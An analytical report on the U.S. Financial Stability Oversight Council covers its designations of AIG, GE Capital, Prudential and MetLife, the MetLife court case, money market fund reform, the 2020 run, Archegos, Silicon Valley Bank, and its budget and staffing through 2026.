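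The filter was better at identifying a single large firm like Lehman than a group of smaller firms with the same investments. Suppose each of the ten firms held $49 billion of the same asset instead of $100 million. At leverage of 20, all of them would exceed the leverage threshold, but none would reach the $50 billion asset threshold. Together they would own $490 billion of the asset, and a 1% fall in its price would force them to sell about $93 billion of it. In a footnote, the Council reserved the right to add together investment funds that had the same manager, particularly if their investments were nearly identical, but it made no similar provision for unrelated firms that owned the same assets.

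### Three insurers and a lender

The first designations came 15 months after the rule, and almost three years after the Dodd-Frank Act.

| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 8, 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 8, 2013 | June 28, 2016 | Council vote |
| Prudential Financial | September 19, 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
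| MetLife | December 18, 2014 | March 30, 2016 | Court ruling |

AIG was the obvious candidate, because its 2008 rescue was one reason Congress created the designation power. The Federal Reserve's vice chairman, Donald Kohn, had told the Senate in 2009 that "no one was minding the whole company". Prudential, another large insurer, was designated within three months of AIG.

GE Capital was the finance arm of the manufacturer General Electric. It lent to 57 million American consumers and more than 243,000 commercial customers, and borrowed much of the money for short periods. Among its reasons for the designation, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) later noted that GE Capital was the largest issuer of commercial paper, the short-term IOUs that companies sell to raise cash. It had $43 billion outstanding, which was only 3.3% of the market, but money market funds held a lot of that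 paper.

The Council reasoned that a default by GE Capital could cause losses at several of these funds and lead savers to pull out of money market funds generally, as they had after Lehman's failure. The funds would then stop buying other companies' commercial paper, including that of large banks. If GE Capital could no longer borrow, it might also have to sell loans and other assets like those the banks held, lowering their value. The Council thought that losing GE Capital's own lending, for instance to mid-sized businesses and airlines, could make matters worse.

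MetLife's case is the best documented, because its lawsuit put a redacted copy of the Council's 341-page explanation into the court record. MetLife was the country's largest publicly traded insurer, with more than $900 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve supervised it as a bank holding company until 2013, when MetLife sold its bank. Congress had tried to prevent companies from leaving supervision this way only if they were large bank holding companies that had taken capital from the 2008 bailout program. Those companies would be treated as designated nonbanks even after giving up their holding company status, unless the Council released them. Only Zions Bank has tested the provision, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Council released it in 2018.

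The Council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was in Stage 3. Over the next 17 months MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages and met the Council's staff a dozen times. In its later brief to the appeals court, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) explained that it was concerned about MetLife's capital markets activities as well as its traditional life insurance. MetLife borrowed from institutional investors through contracts called funding agreements, and lent securities in return for cash collateral. Many of its counterparties in this business were large financial companies with ties to one another.

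Some of MetLife's contracts let customers and counterparties demand cash. If enough of them did so at once, MetLife might have to sell assets that were hard to sell quickly, such as some corporate bonds and real estate. State insurance regulators supervised its subsidiaries, but the Council thought they generally protected policyholders, not the wider financial system. MetLife also moved risks between its own subsidiaries through "captive reinsurance", which lowered the capital the states required but left the parent company with the risk.

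The vote was 9 to 1, with the independent insurance expert dissenting. The expert shared some of the concerns about MetLife's activities but disagreed about the likely effects of its distress and about the state regulators' ability to handle it. The expert suggested that the Council should have considered the Act's other test, which is whether a company's activities themselves could threaten stability, even if the company is healthy. The nonvoting state insurance commissioner also had "serious concerns", mainly that the Council had not properly considered how well state regulation worked. The director of the Federal Insurance Office raised no concerns.

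In the MetLife case, the Council's most contested, the other voting members outvoted the colleague who was there to help them understand the insurance industry. The dissent does not prove that the majority was wrong, because an insurance specialist may also underestimate dangers from outside insurance. MetLife was not the only company to divide the members. The Congressional Research Service notes that some votes to designate companies, and some votes to release them, were not unanimous.

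### The asset managers that the Council left alone

Of the 41 comment letters on the Council's 2011 proposal, 12 came from insurers and eight came from the asset management industry, which runs mutual funds and other investments for clients. The insurers argued that they had little leverage or short-term debt and that states already regulated them closely. The asset managers argued that they were unlikely to threaten stability, and some added that the enhanced standards made no sense for them because a manager is legally separate from the funds it runs. The Council refused to exempt any industry in advance.

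In 2014 the Council asked for public comment on the systemic risks of asset management, but it never designated an asset manager. The Congressional Research Service reports that the industry and the SEC, which regulates asset managers, stopped the idea early.

The fund industry had a reasonable objection to designation as a remedy. If a fund loses money, its investors bear the loss, so requiring the manager to hold more capital would do little to keep them from leaving. If they leave, the fund must sell assets, whatever the state of the manager's own balance sheet. Asset management can still do harm, because funds run by different managers can own the same bonds and face withdrawals in the same week, which is close to the problem of the ten firms. The Council therefore needs some control action other than designation for asset management.

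### MetLife in court

MetLife sued in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Judge Rosemary Collyer had to apply the Act's "arbitrary and capricious" test, which is normally hard for a challenger to meet. She canceled the designation on March 30, 2016. Her opinion stayed sealed until the following week, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016).

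MetLife's first argument was that its foreign insurance business did not count as "financial", so too little of the company was financial for the Council to designate it. Collyer (2016) rejected this in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, but then found against the Council on three points.

Collyer first found that the Council had changed how it used the six categories. In its 2012 guidance, the Council wrote that three of them, leverage, cash risk and existing regulation, would help it assess a company's vulnerability to distress. In the MetLife decision, it used all six only to assess what would happen if MetLife were already in distress. An agency may change its approach if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but the Council insisted that it had changed nothing. Collyer found that this alone made the decision arbitrary.

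She also found that the Council had not applied its own definition of a threat. It had added up others' exposure to MetLife and repeatedly wrote that they "could sustain losses" if the company failed, but it never estimated those losses or showed how they would damage the economy. MetLife had asked the Council to subtract $48.7 billion of exposures for which creditors held collateral. The Council refused, saying that the creditors would sell the collateral and drive down prices, which would spread the damage. Collyer replied that this danger belonged in the Council's analysis of asset liquidation, and that the Council had not put a figure on it there either.

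Finally, Collyer faulted the Council for deliberately ignoring what designation would cost MetLife. In 2015 the Supreme Court had ruled, in *Michigan v. EPA*, that the EPA could not ignore cost when the law told it to regulate if "appropriate and necessary". The Dodd-Frank Act tells the Council to consider any other "risk-related" factors it deems appropriate. Collyer reasoned that billions of dollars in new costs might weaken MetLife and make distress more likely, so cost was a risk-related factor that the Council had to consider.

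The government appealed in April. Its best argument was that the Act allows designation if a company's distress "could pose a threat" to financial stability, so Congress had told the Council to assume the distress and study the consequences. The Financial Stability Oversight Council cited Kohn's testimony that AIG collapsed because it had not protected itself against a very unlikely event, a massive slump in housing and the economy. If the Council had to show that a company was likely to fail, it could not act against the large, apparently healthy companies that Congress had in mind. Nor can anyone predict who will lose how much in a crisis whose cause and size are unknown.

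The Council also denied ever promising to estimate a company's probability of failure. It had said it would examine leverage, liquidity risk and regulation, and it had examined all three at MetLife. A heavily indebted company is more likely to fail, and its failure also does more damage because it owes more to others and has more to sell. The same facts can therefore help assess either the likelihood of failure or the damage it would cause.

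This is a strong defense of the Council's method, and safety engineers would recognize it. Leveson also puts less weight on how likely a part is to fail than on whether the system would stay within safe limits. But the argument is a weaker defense of the MetLife decision, because a reader of the 2012 guidance would have expected the Council to discuss MetLife's vulnerability before the consequences of its failure. The Council could have amended the guidance or explained in its decision why vulnerability did not matter, but it did neither.

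Collyer was also right about the collateral. Forced sales of collateral can do harm, as the ten firms show, but a lender that recovers its money by selling collateral has not also lost it. The Council could have avoided this confusion without an exact forecast by estimating a range of losses with and without collateral, and a range of price falls for the assets MetLife would have to sell. The estimates would have been rough, and MetLife would have attacked them, but a court could have seen how the Council reasoned from MetLife's distress to damage in the wider economy.

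The cost ruling is much harder to defend. All ten factors in the Act concern the company's activities, finances and regulation, and the catch-all phrase lets the Council decide which other risks matter. The Federal Reserve also had not yet written the standards that would apply to MetLife, so nobody knew what they would cost. The Act lets the Federal Reserve write them after a designation, but Collyer wanted the Council to consider the cost beforehand. The Council added a cost-benefit test to its guidance in 2019 and removed it in 2023.

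Drafters of the Dodd-Frank Act supported the appeal in a brief available from the Constitutional Accountability Center (2017), a legal advocacy group. They warned that the ruling could make it difficult or even impossible for the Council to play the role Congress intended.

The D.C. Circuit heard arguments in the appeal on October 24, 2016, two weeks before the presidential election, but never ruled on it. The court paused the case in May 2017, and on January 18, 2018, the new administration and MetLife agreed to end it, according to Law360's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight*. The Financial Stability Oversight Council and MetLife gave no reasons in their *Joint Stipulated Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal* (2018). Five days later the court closed the case with a short order, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018).

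Collyer's opinion therefore stands, but no higher court has reviewed it. Other judges do not have to follow it, though a company fighting a designation will certainly cite it. Collyer did not say that MetLife was safe or forbid the Council to try again with a better explanation. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of the Council starting to designate any company since 2014.

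### How the other three got out

The Council must review each designation every year. Ending a designation takes the same vote as making one, a two-thirds majority that includes the Treasury Secretary. GE Capital was the first company released this way. In early 2015 it began meeting with staff of the member agencies to discuss its planned changes and how much they would reduce the risk it posed. In March 2016 it asked the Council to end its designation.

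By then it had sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86%. Its commercial paper, which had been the Council's main worry, was down 88%, and the loans and leases on its books were down 74%, according to Council figures collected by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a research group in Washington. In its request for release, GE listed the businesses it had exited, including all consumer lending in the United States, nearly all commercial real estate lending, and almost all lending to mid-sized American companies. It no longer owned a bank in the United States. The Council voted unanimously to release it, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016).

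For GE Capital, the Council could show that each danger it had named in 2013 had shrunk. The same administration designated and released the company, so the release is hard to attribute to a change in political views.

The Council released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, under a new Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin. The Congressional Research Service found the public evidence in these cases much less clear. Prudential's total assets had grown since 2013. The Council published a 66-page explanation for releasing the company but blacked out much of the evidence. Much of the rest contradicted the idea that Prudential had become less important to the financial system.

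Prudential's growth alone does not show that releasing it was a mistake, because a company can grow and still become safer, for instance by relying less on money that its creditors can withdraw. The Council may also have been wrong to designate it in 2013 and right to release it in 2018. But in 2013 the Council told the public that Prudential's distress could endanger the economy, and five years later it said the opposite about a larger company. Without the confidential figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Prudential changed or the members' opinions did. In a safety control structure, whoever oversees the controller needs to know which it was, in order to tell whether the danger went away or the controller stopped looking for it.

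### The eight utilities that stayed

In 2012 the Council also designated eight financial market utilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, all eight were still designated in November 2025, and the Council had added no others. Two settle payments and currency trades under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The Depository Trust Company holds securities and settles trades in them. The other five are clearinghouses, including ICE Clear Credit, which handles credit default swaps, the contracts that had cost AIG the most.

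These designations caused little controversy, although the utilities have fewer ways to escape designation than the nonbanks had. A utility can ask the Council for a hearing but cannot challenge the outcome in court, and the Council does not have to review the utility's designation every year.

Designation changed less for the utilities than for the four nonbanks. Each utility kept its existing regulator, and the new rules covered risk management, which clearinghouses already knew. A designated insurer got an unfamiliar federal supervisor on top of its state ones, and the prospect of rules designed for banks. The utilities also gained accounts at the Federal Reserve and the right to borrow from it. The four nonbanks got no such benefit, and their competitors did not face the same rules.

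The Council also needed fewer assumptions to show that a clearinghouse's failure would matter, because every member would have trouble completing its trades. With MetLife, it had to explain how one insurer's losses would spread through other companies and several markets. Designation succeeded with the utilities, but this was the easier part of the job, because the dangerous connections run through one visible institution.

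### Did designation change anything?

Mnuchin argued in 2019 that designation had worked. He said it had "encouraged all these companies to de-risk", and that it was good news that no company remained designated. On this view, a company can avoid stricter supervision by becoming smaller or simpler, and an empty list means that the policy worked.

GE Capital is good evidence for this view. It discussed its plans with the agencies in advance, changed the features that had worried them, and then asked for release. Getting out of Federal Reserve supervision was clearly one of General Electric's aims, but it may also have had commercial reasons to sell the businesses, so it might have sold them even if the Council had left it alone.

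Mnuchin's "all" is harder to support, because at most one of the four companies clearly did what the theory predicts. MetLife left because of a court ruling, so the Council never had to find that the company had become safer. Prudential had grown, and the published evidence does not settle whether AIG had become safer.

Even GE Capital's sales made the financial system safer only if the buyers were better able to hold what they bought. Goldman Sachs's bank took over the last of GE Capital's American deposits, so that business stayed under federal bank supervision. But some loans may have gone to lenders that were less closely supervised than GE Capital. A macroprudential controller would want to track where each loan went, but the Council's job was to judge the company, and it could release GE Capital without doing so.

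A less flattering reading is that the Council chose the companies but the Federal Reserve never fully applied the control. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Reserve proposed enhanced prudential standards for nonbanks but never finished them. The three insurers left before it had completed any such standards for them. A July 2015 notice, which Collyer cites in a footnote to her opinion, did apply enhanced standards to GE Capital, so the Service slightly overstates the case when it says the standards never applied to any of the four. But GE Capital was already planning its exit by then, and the Council released it 11 months later.

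Part of the difficulty was that the Federal Reserve's standards were for banks. A bank typically funds long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. A life insurer may owe money 30 years from now and struggle to find investments that last as long. Rules that protect a bank from a run do not suit a life insurer very well, and the Federal Reserve had trouble adapting them. The Congressional Research Service adds that, as a result, the Federal Reserve could never clearly explain the benefits of the standards.

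Designation still had some effect without them. The Federal Reserve gained authority to examine the companies, and most of the figures the Council used in 2016 to judge whether GE Capital had changed came from the company's reports to the Federal Reserve. In Leveson's terms, designation improved the feedback, but most of the control action was missing.

The two readings can both hold. A company that does not know how strict its future rules will be has a reason to shrink before they arrive, so the unfinished standards may have influenced GE Capital. But the company has little reason to shrink if it can win in court or expects the next Treasury Secretary to release it. After 2016 an insurer had grounds to hope for either, and waiting would have cost it far less than selling half of its business. Prudential was designated for five years and was released before the Federal Reserve had decided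 how much extra capital, if any, it should hold.

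## Warnings, recommendations and market stress, 2012 to 2026

After the Council released Prudential in October 2018, it had to rely mostly on persuasion. It could warn Congress and the public about a danger, or urge a regulator to deal with one, but somebody else had to act. The table shows how often the Council used its main powers up to November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

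| Power | Use up to November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Annual report to Congress | Every year |
| Designating nonbanks | Four companies, in 2013 and 2014 |
| Designating financial market utilities | Eight, all in 2012 |
| Section 120 recommendation | Once, in 2012 |
| Designating payment, clearing or settlement activities | Never |
| Proposing who should regulate a disputed company or product (119) | Never |
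| Setting aside a consumer-bureau rule (1023) | Never |
| Grave-threat measures (121) | Never |
| Emergency leverage limit (165(j)) | Never |
| Denying federal help to firms that deal in swaps (716) | Never |

The Council does not deserve blame for leaving its emergency powers unused, because the country may not have needed them. Its members have also not argued in public over who regulates what, so it has had no occasion to use its procedure for settling such disputes. It is harder to explain why the Council has used Section 120 only once. Congress wrote that section for ordinary times, and it covers any risky financial activity that a regulator already has authority over.

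The Council has also made informal recommendations. It proposed capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big mortgage companies under government control, and their regulator adopted them. It has rarely asked Congress for legislation, and Congress has not acted on any of its requests. Only a recommendation under Section 120 obliges a regulator to respond, and the Council has tried that only with money market funds.

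### How a fixed price invites a run

A money market fund pools cash from individuals, companies and pension funds and lends it for short periods. Government funds lend almost entirely to the federal government and its agencies. Prime funds also lend to banks and companies, often by buying commercial paper, and usually pay a little more interest. A 1983 SEC rule let both kinds price every share at exactly $1.00, as long as the true value stayed within half a cent of that.

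The rounding rewards investors who leave first. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and its holdings lose 0.4% of their value, so each share is worth 99.6 cents. The fund still pays $1.00 a share to anyone who leaves. If the holders of 30 shares do so, it pays out $30 and has $69.60 left for the other 70 shares, or 99.4 cents each, so the investors who stay bear the whole loss. Each share is now worth over half a cent less than $1.00, and the fund's directors must consider cutting the price, which the industry calls "breaking the buck".

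Fund managers often covered such losses themselves. By 2012, SEC staff had counted more than 300 occasions since the 1980s when a manager supported a fund or asked the SEC for relief (Schapiro, 2012, *Statement of SEC Chairman Mary L. Schapiro on Money Market Fund Reform*). No law required managers to help, and some could not afford to.

In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion prime money market fund, fell below $1 a share after Lehman Brothers failed. Within days investors took more than $300 billion out of prime funds, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012), and even the strongest companies could not sell commercial paper. To help stop the run, the Treasury guaranteed more than $3 trillion of fund shares and the Federal Reserve set up emergency lending programs.

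### A chairman asks for help against her own commission

In early 2010 the SEC required money market funds to hold safer, shorter-term assets and to keep a minimum amount in assets they could quickly turn into cash, but it did not change their $1.00 share price. Mary Schapiro, its chairman, spent the next two and a half years preparing a second round of changes to address the price. On August 22, 2012, she announced that three of the five commissioners would not support publishing a proposal for comment, and she urged "other policymakers" to act instead.

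Two of the three, Troy Paredes and Daniel Gallagher, answered that they were "dismayed" by Schapiro's statement and that the evidence did not support her changes, according to *Commissioners Paredes and Gallagher Issue Joint Statement on Money Fund Reform* (2012), on Jim Hamilton's blog. The Congressional Research Service notes that Schapiro reportedly asked for the Section 120 procedure because she could not get a majority. Treasury Secretary Geithner then wrote to the Council's members proposing that they use the power for the first time, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *FSOC and Money Market Fund Reform* (2012). The Council voted unanimously on November 13 to publish a proposed recommendation, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper's *FSOC Recommends and Seeks Comment on Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012).

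As a member of the Council, SEC chair Schapiro could vote for a recommendation to her own commission, which had just refused to follow her. Congress had given the SEC five commissioners so that its chair could not decide alone. Some of the other commissioners resented the Council, and in 2014 several reportedly complained that they could not attend its meetings. A majority of the commissioners could still reject a final recommendation.

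The Council proposed three alternatives and said the SEC could combine them. One was to let the share price float with the market value of the fund's holdings. In the example above, investors who left would get 99.6 cents a share, and the remaining shares would still be worth 99.6 cents.

The second alternative was to keep the $1.00 price but have the fund hold a buffer of up to 1% of its assets against losses. For 30 days, the fund would also hold back 3% of an investor's recent peak balance above $100,000. An investor who withdrew $1.1 million would get $1.07 million immediately and the other $30,000 a month later, minus a share of any losses the buffer couldn't cover, so leaving early would no longer be a sure way to avoid losses. The third alternative was a larger buffer of 3%, possibly with stricter rules on what the fund could hold.

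The Financial Stability Oversight Council also mentioned an outside proposal under which a fund could respond to market stress by charging a fee for withdrawals or closing a "gate" to suspend them. The Council asked anyone who favored this to address the concern that fees and gates might make runs across the whole industry more likely.

In its only use of Section 120, the Council never adopted a final recommendation, so the SEC's 90-day deadline to act or explain itself never took effect.

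### What the SEC adopted in 2014

The SEC proposed its own rules in June 2013 and adopted final rules on July 23, 2014, by 3 votes to 2. Gallagher and Luis Aguilar, two of the three commissioners who had blocked Schapiro, voted in favor, according to the industry news service Crane Data.

Under the rules (SEC, 2014), prime funds for institutions had to let their share price float, while government funds and funds for individuals could keep the $1.00 price. The SEC also applied fees and gates to all funds except government funds. If such a fund's "weekly liquid assets", which it could turn into cash within about a week, fell below 30% of its total assets, its directors could charge up to 2% on withdrawals or suspend them for up to 10 business days. Below 10%, the fund had to charge 1% unless its directors decided otherwise. Each fund also had to publish its level of liquid assets on its website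 every day.

Jacob Lew, who had succeeded Geithner as Treasury Secretary, praised the Council for encouraging the SEC to act, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SC Discusses Money Market Funds* (2014). The votes partly support his view, because two commissioners who had opposed a proposal in 2012 supported final rules less than two years later. But by then the SEC also had new analysis from its own economists, and the rules did not include the buffers that the Council had proposed. The Council probably helped keep the subject under discussion, but outsiders cannot tell whether it changed anyone's vote.

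The Council also gave up its chance to judge the SEC's rules when it left its recommendation unfinished. Under Section 120, if the SEC had answered a final recommendation with different rules, the Council would have had to decide whether they were an acceptable substitute, and it could have objected to the gates then.

### The run of March 2020

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic led investors to seek cash. The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) lists the withdrawals from each type of fund.

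| Type of fund | Period in March 2020 | Share of assets withdrawn | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional prime, open to the public | March 11 to 24 | 30% | about $100 billion |
| Institutional prime, private | March 9 to 20 | 6% | $17 billion |
| Prime for individuals | last three weeks | 11% | $48 billion |
| Tax-exempt | March 12 to 25 | 8% | $12 billion |

Government funds took in a record $838 billion during the month. Schroeder and Price (2020) reported for Reuters that withdrawals from prime funds were larger, as a share of assets, than in September 2008. On March 18 the Federal Reserve began offering banks cheap loans to buy securities from the funds, and the Treasury put up $10 billion to cover possible losses. The loans peaked in early April at just over $50 billion, about 5% of the assets in prime and tax-exempt funds. By then withdrawals had slowed sharply.

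No fund charged a fee or closed a gate, but the SEC concluded that the possibility had been enough to make investors leave. Investors could see on a fund's website how close it was to the 30% line, and a company that keeps its payroll money in a fund can't easily wait 10 business days for it. Managers also wanted to stay above the line, which gave them a reason to sell longer-term holdings into a frozen market instead of using the liquid assets they kept for this situation.

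The Council had worried about something close to this in November 2012, 20 months before the SEC adopted the gates, though it had not claimed to know that gates would cause runs.

The floating price, which the Council had proposed, didn't prevent the run either. Public institutional prime funds already had floating prices and lost the largest share of their assets. But their investors had also been the quickest to leave in earlier crises, and the funds were subject to both floating prices and gates, so the two effects can't be separated. Private institutional funds lost only 6%. Asset managers set up many of those funds to hold cash for their own affiliates, so who the investors are may matter as much as the rules.

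Several fund companies told the SEC that money market funds had not been a significant cause of the freeze in short-term lending. Others, including the advocacy group Better Markets, said the funds had spread the trouble and forced the government to intervene. The SEC agreed that the funds were only part of the market but found that they had both contributed to the stress and suffered from it. That seems right, since hedge funds and bond funds were also selling.

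The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which Schapiro had called a "precursor" to the Council, published the official review in December 2020. The U.S. Treasury's *President's Working Group on Financial Markets Releases Report on Money Market Funds* (2020) introduced the report, which set out options for reform. The following June, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2021) said in a one-page statement that it was "encouraged" by the SEC's work and would continue to monitor it, but it made no recommendation.

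The SEC adopted new rules in July 2023, again by 3 votes to 2. This was the third overhaul since 2010, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Adopts Further Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023). The SEC abolished the gates and raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%. It also required institutional prime and tax-exempt funds to charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets, so that investors who leave pay the cost of selling assets to repay them. The SEC considered capital buffers and holding back part of an investor's balance, both of which the Council had suggested in 2012, but adopted neither.

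By then investors had moved much of their money out of prime funds, which shrank from about $1.7 trillion in September 2012 to $1 trillion in March 2023. Government funds grew from about $890 billion to $4.4 trillion over the same period. This shift has probably made runs less dangerous, because frightened investors moved into government funds in 2020 rather than out of them. The current rules came almost 15 years after the Reserve Primary Fund collapsed, and they have not yet been through a crisis.

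### Treasuries, Archegos and Silicon Valley Bank

Investors usually buy Treasury securities during a panic. In March 2020 so many wanted cash that the Treasury market came under strain too, and the Federal Reserve ended up buying $1.6 trillion of Treasuries and other securities. A November 2021 staff report from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC found that investors had tried to sell more than dealers could absorb. The sellers included hedge funds that had bought Treasuries with borrowed money, much like the ten firms with the same leverage cap.

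Congress had created the Council for this kind of problem. The SEC regulates dealers in government securities, the CFTC oversees the futures that hedge funds trade against them, and the Federal Reserve supervises the banking groups that own many of the dealers. The heads of all three sit on the Council with the Treasury Secretary. Yet the agencies worked out their response in a smaller group. The Congressional Research Service reports that, since 2020, small groups of members have dealt with the Treasury market, money market funds and stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value) outside the Council. The Council highlighted all three in its 2021 annual report but made no recommendations on the Treasury market or stablecoins.

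A group of four agencies can probably work faster than a council of 15 people, and the smaller group got results. In December 2023 the SEC required dealers to put many more Treasury trades through a clearinghouse, which can see more of the market than any one dealer. The Council returned to the subject in May 2026, when its members heard a staff presentation on how the requirement would affect the market's structure and resilience, according to Mondo Visione's *US Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting On May 6, 2026* (2026).

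Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of one trader, Bill Hwang, collapsed in late March 2021. It had bet on a few stocks through swaps, contracts in which a bank holds the shares and the client takes the gains and losses. Several banks had sold Archegos similar swaps, and none could see how large its bets with the others were. When the stocks fell, Archegos could not pay, and the banks sold the shares and lost more than $10 billion, about $5.5 billion of it at Credit Suisse.

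The regulators also lacked feedback. Firms that manage only one family's money, as Archegos did, don't have to file the confidential reports that hedge funds give the SEC. Congress had ordered public reporting of the kind of swaps Archegos used in 2010, but the SEC's requirement did not take effect until November 2021, eight months after the firm collapsed. The Office of Financial Research had the legal power to demand data from Archegos or its banks, but it would first have needed a reason to ask for it.

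Better data might not have prevented the losses. Lawyers hired by Credit Suisse to investigate found that its staff had seen the risk growing and failed to control it. In July 2023, after UBS had taken over Credit Suisse, the Federal Reserve fined UBS $268.5 million over Credit Suisse's dealings with Archegos. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024, partly because Archegos had misled its banks about its holdings. The losses did not spread to the wider financial system, but the Council deserves little credit for that.

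The Council had identified the danger behind Silicon Valley Bank's failure in advance. When interest rates rise, older bonds that pay less lose value. The bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds while rates were low, and most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

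In its 2022 annual report, the Council described the danger of rising interest rates to banks, insurers and pension funds in a text box on page 38. The Congressional Research Service notes that regulators took no public action before the spring of 2023, when three of the four largest bank failures in American history occurred.

The Federal Reserve and California's regulator supervised the bank and could have acted. In a review the Federal Reserve published in April 2023, Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers and directors first. But he also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little about the problems they did find. After the failure, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation protected all the bank's depositors, and the Federal Reserve offered banks new emergency loans.

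The Council's strongest powers did not cover Silicon Valley Bank. Designation is for nonbanks, and the grave-threat measures are for bank groups with at least $250 billion in assets. The Council could have made a Section 120 recommendation on interest-rate risk, but that takes months, while a supervisor who read the text box could have called the bank the same day. In 2012 the Council allowed 60 days for public comment, and a regulator then has 90 days to respond. On that schedule, the Council would have had to publish a proposal by early October 2022 to get an answer before the bank failed, and banks would have needed more time to follow any new rule.

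### Annual reports, auditors and staff

The Council's annual reports run to hundreds of pages, and the Congressional Research Service finds that many topics and recommendations recur every year. The Council most often recommends that agencies monitor a problem or continue what they are already doing. The Service doubts that this conveys any urgency, and suggests that the reports could be a way for officials to protect themselves from blame if something goes wrong.

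Long lists also make the Council's foresight hard to judge, because a report that covers nearly every danger in finance will partly match whatever happens next. The text box on interest rates was a correct warning, but it was one of many, and the Council gave regulators no particular reason to start with it.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council changed the format of its annual report in December 2025. The *2025 Annual Report* (2025) makes recommendations on four priorities: the Treasury market, cybersecurity, bank regulation and AI. A separate part covers developments that the Council thinks worth watching, so regulators can at least see where to look first. In *Remarks Before the US Financial Stability Oversight Council*, SEC chairman Atkins (2025) called the result "clearer" and "more coherent".

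The signed statements that Congress requires from the voting members were less useful. In 2025 nine members signed the same paragraph, so a reader cannot tell whether any of them disagreed. They agreed that more action was needed, but mainly asked agencies to address the issues in the report and continue to carry out the law.

Congress has not pressed hard for better answers. Its committees have not always scheduled the Treasury Secretary's yearly testimony and have rarely called the director of the Office of Financial Research as a witness.

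GAO has criticized the Council's monitoring since the Council's early years. GAO's *Financial Stability* (2012) acknowledged that the job was inherently difficult, partly because no two crises develop in exactly the same way, but said the Council's approach might not find threats that its member agencies had missed. In testimony to Congress, GAO (2014) repeated that the Council had no comprehensive, systematic way to identify emerging threats. Of the two Office of Financial Research tools it had examined, one did not focus on risks to the financial system and the other was still a prototype.

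In September 2023, a few months after the bank failures, GAO again examined what happens after the Council finds a threat. The Council's staff said that recommendations in the annual report could address most risks. GAO replied that the Council's authority did not match its mission, in part because nobody has to follow its recommendations.

The number of staff who might improve the monitoring has risen and fallen with changes of administration. The Council and the Office of Financial Research both grew under Lew, shrank under Mnuchin and grew again under Janet Yellen. In fiscal year 2024 the Office had 162 full-time employees and a budget of $119 million, about twice its 2019 budget before adjusting for inflation. The Council had 36 employees and a budget of $11 million.

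The Treasury then proposed to cut the Office from 196 employees in fiscal 2025 to 72 in fiscal 2026, though its spending would fall by only 22.7%. The House went further in May 2025 and passed a provision to limit the fees that fund the Council and the Office to about $16 million a year, although the two had expected to spend a total of $136 million. The Senate left the provision out. The Office has had no permanent director since 2022, and none of its directors has served a full six-year term.

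Other agencies and universities could replace some of what the Office produces, since the Federal Reserve has its own financial stability division and academics publish similar research. But the Office also collects data on repos (short-term loans backed by securities) that are arranged privately and do not pass through a clearinghouse. Hedge funds use repos to buy Treasuries with borrowed money. If the Office closed, another agency would have to collect those data, assuming one had the authority. Building up this kind of feedback takes years, and frequent changes in staff and budget make it harder.

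### What a quiet year can show

GAO titled its 2023 report *Assessing Effectiveness Could Enhance Response to Systemic Risks*. That is sensible advice, but the Council's effectiveness is hard to assess. If the Council warns about a danger, a regulator acts and no crisis follows, the outcome looks the same as if the danger had never been real. A quiet period may also be due to luck or to bank capital rules that the Council did not write. In 2020 the Federal Reserve's rescue limited the damage, so even the harm that occurred is a poor measure of how weak the system was.

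The Congressional Research Service makes a modest case for the Council: it costs little compared with its member agencies, officials now pay more attention to financial stability, and the committee is already in place if a crisis comes. The Service also presents the opposing case, that the Council has acted slowly and rarely. Counting crises cannot settle the question, but an auditor can check whether the Council identified a danger early, whether it said who should act, and whether they did. In 2022, the Council identified the danger from interest rates early, but regulators took no public action before the banks failed.

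In 2026 the Council's public statements were mostly reassuring. In March its members heard a presentation that covered the effects of increased investment in AI and recent developments in private credit (loans from funds and other nonbanks), according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on March 25, 2026* (2026). After the September 29 meeting, the Treasury announced that the financial system "remains resilient and poised to support economic growth", according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). The members approved a budget of $9.3 million for fiscal 2027, less than the Council had in 2024.

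The sharp drop in AI companies' shares that autumn does not show that the Council was wrong in September. A resilient system can take a large drop in prices without cutting off credit to the rest of the economy, and investors who bought shares with their own money can lose a lot without harming anyone else. The Council had also written in its December 2025 report that prices in several kinds of assets were high relative to their fundamentals. The remark did not single out AI, but someone who read it had less reason to be surprised by the drop.

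Debt is the bigger concern, because lenders share the losses when a borrower cannot repay. The Bank of England has warned that heavy borrowing for AI could increase the risks to financial stability.

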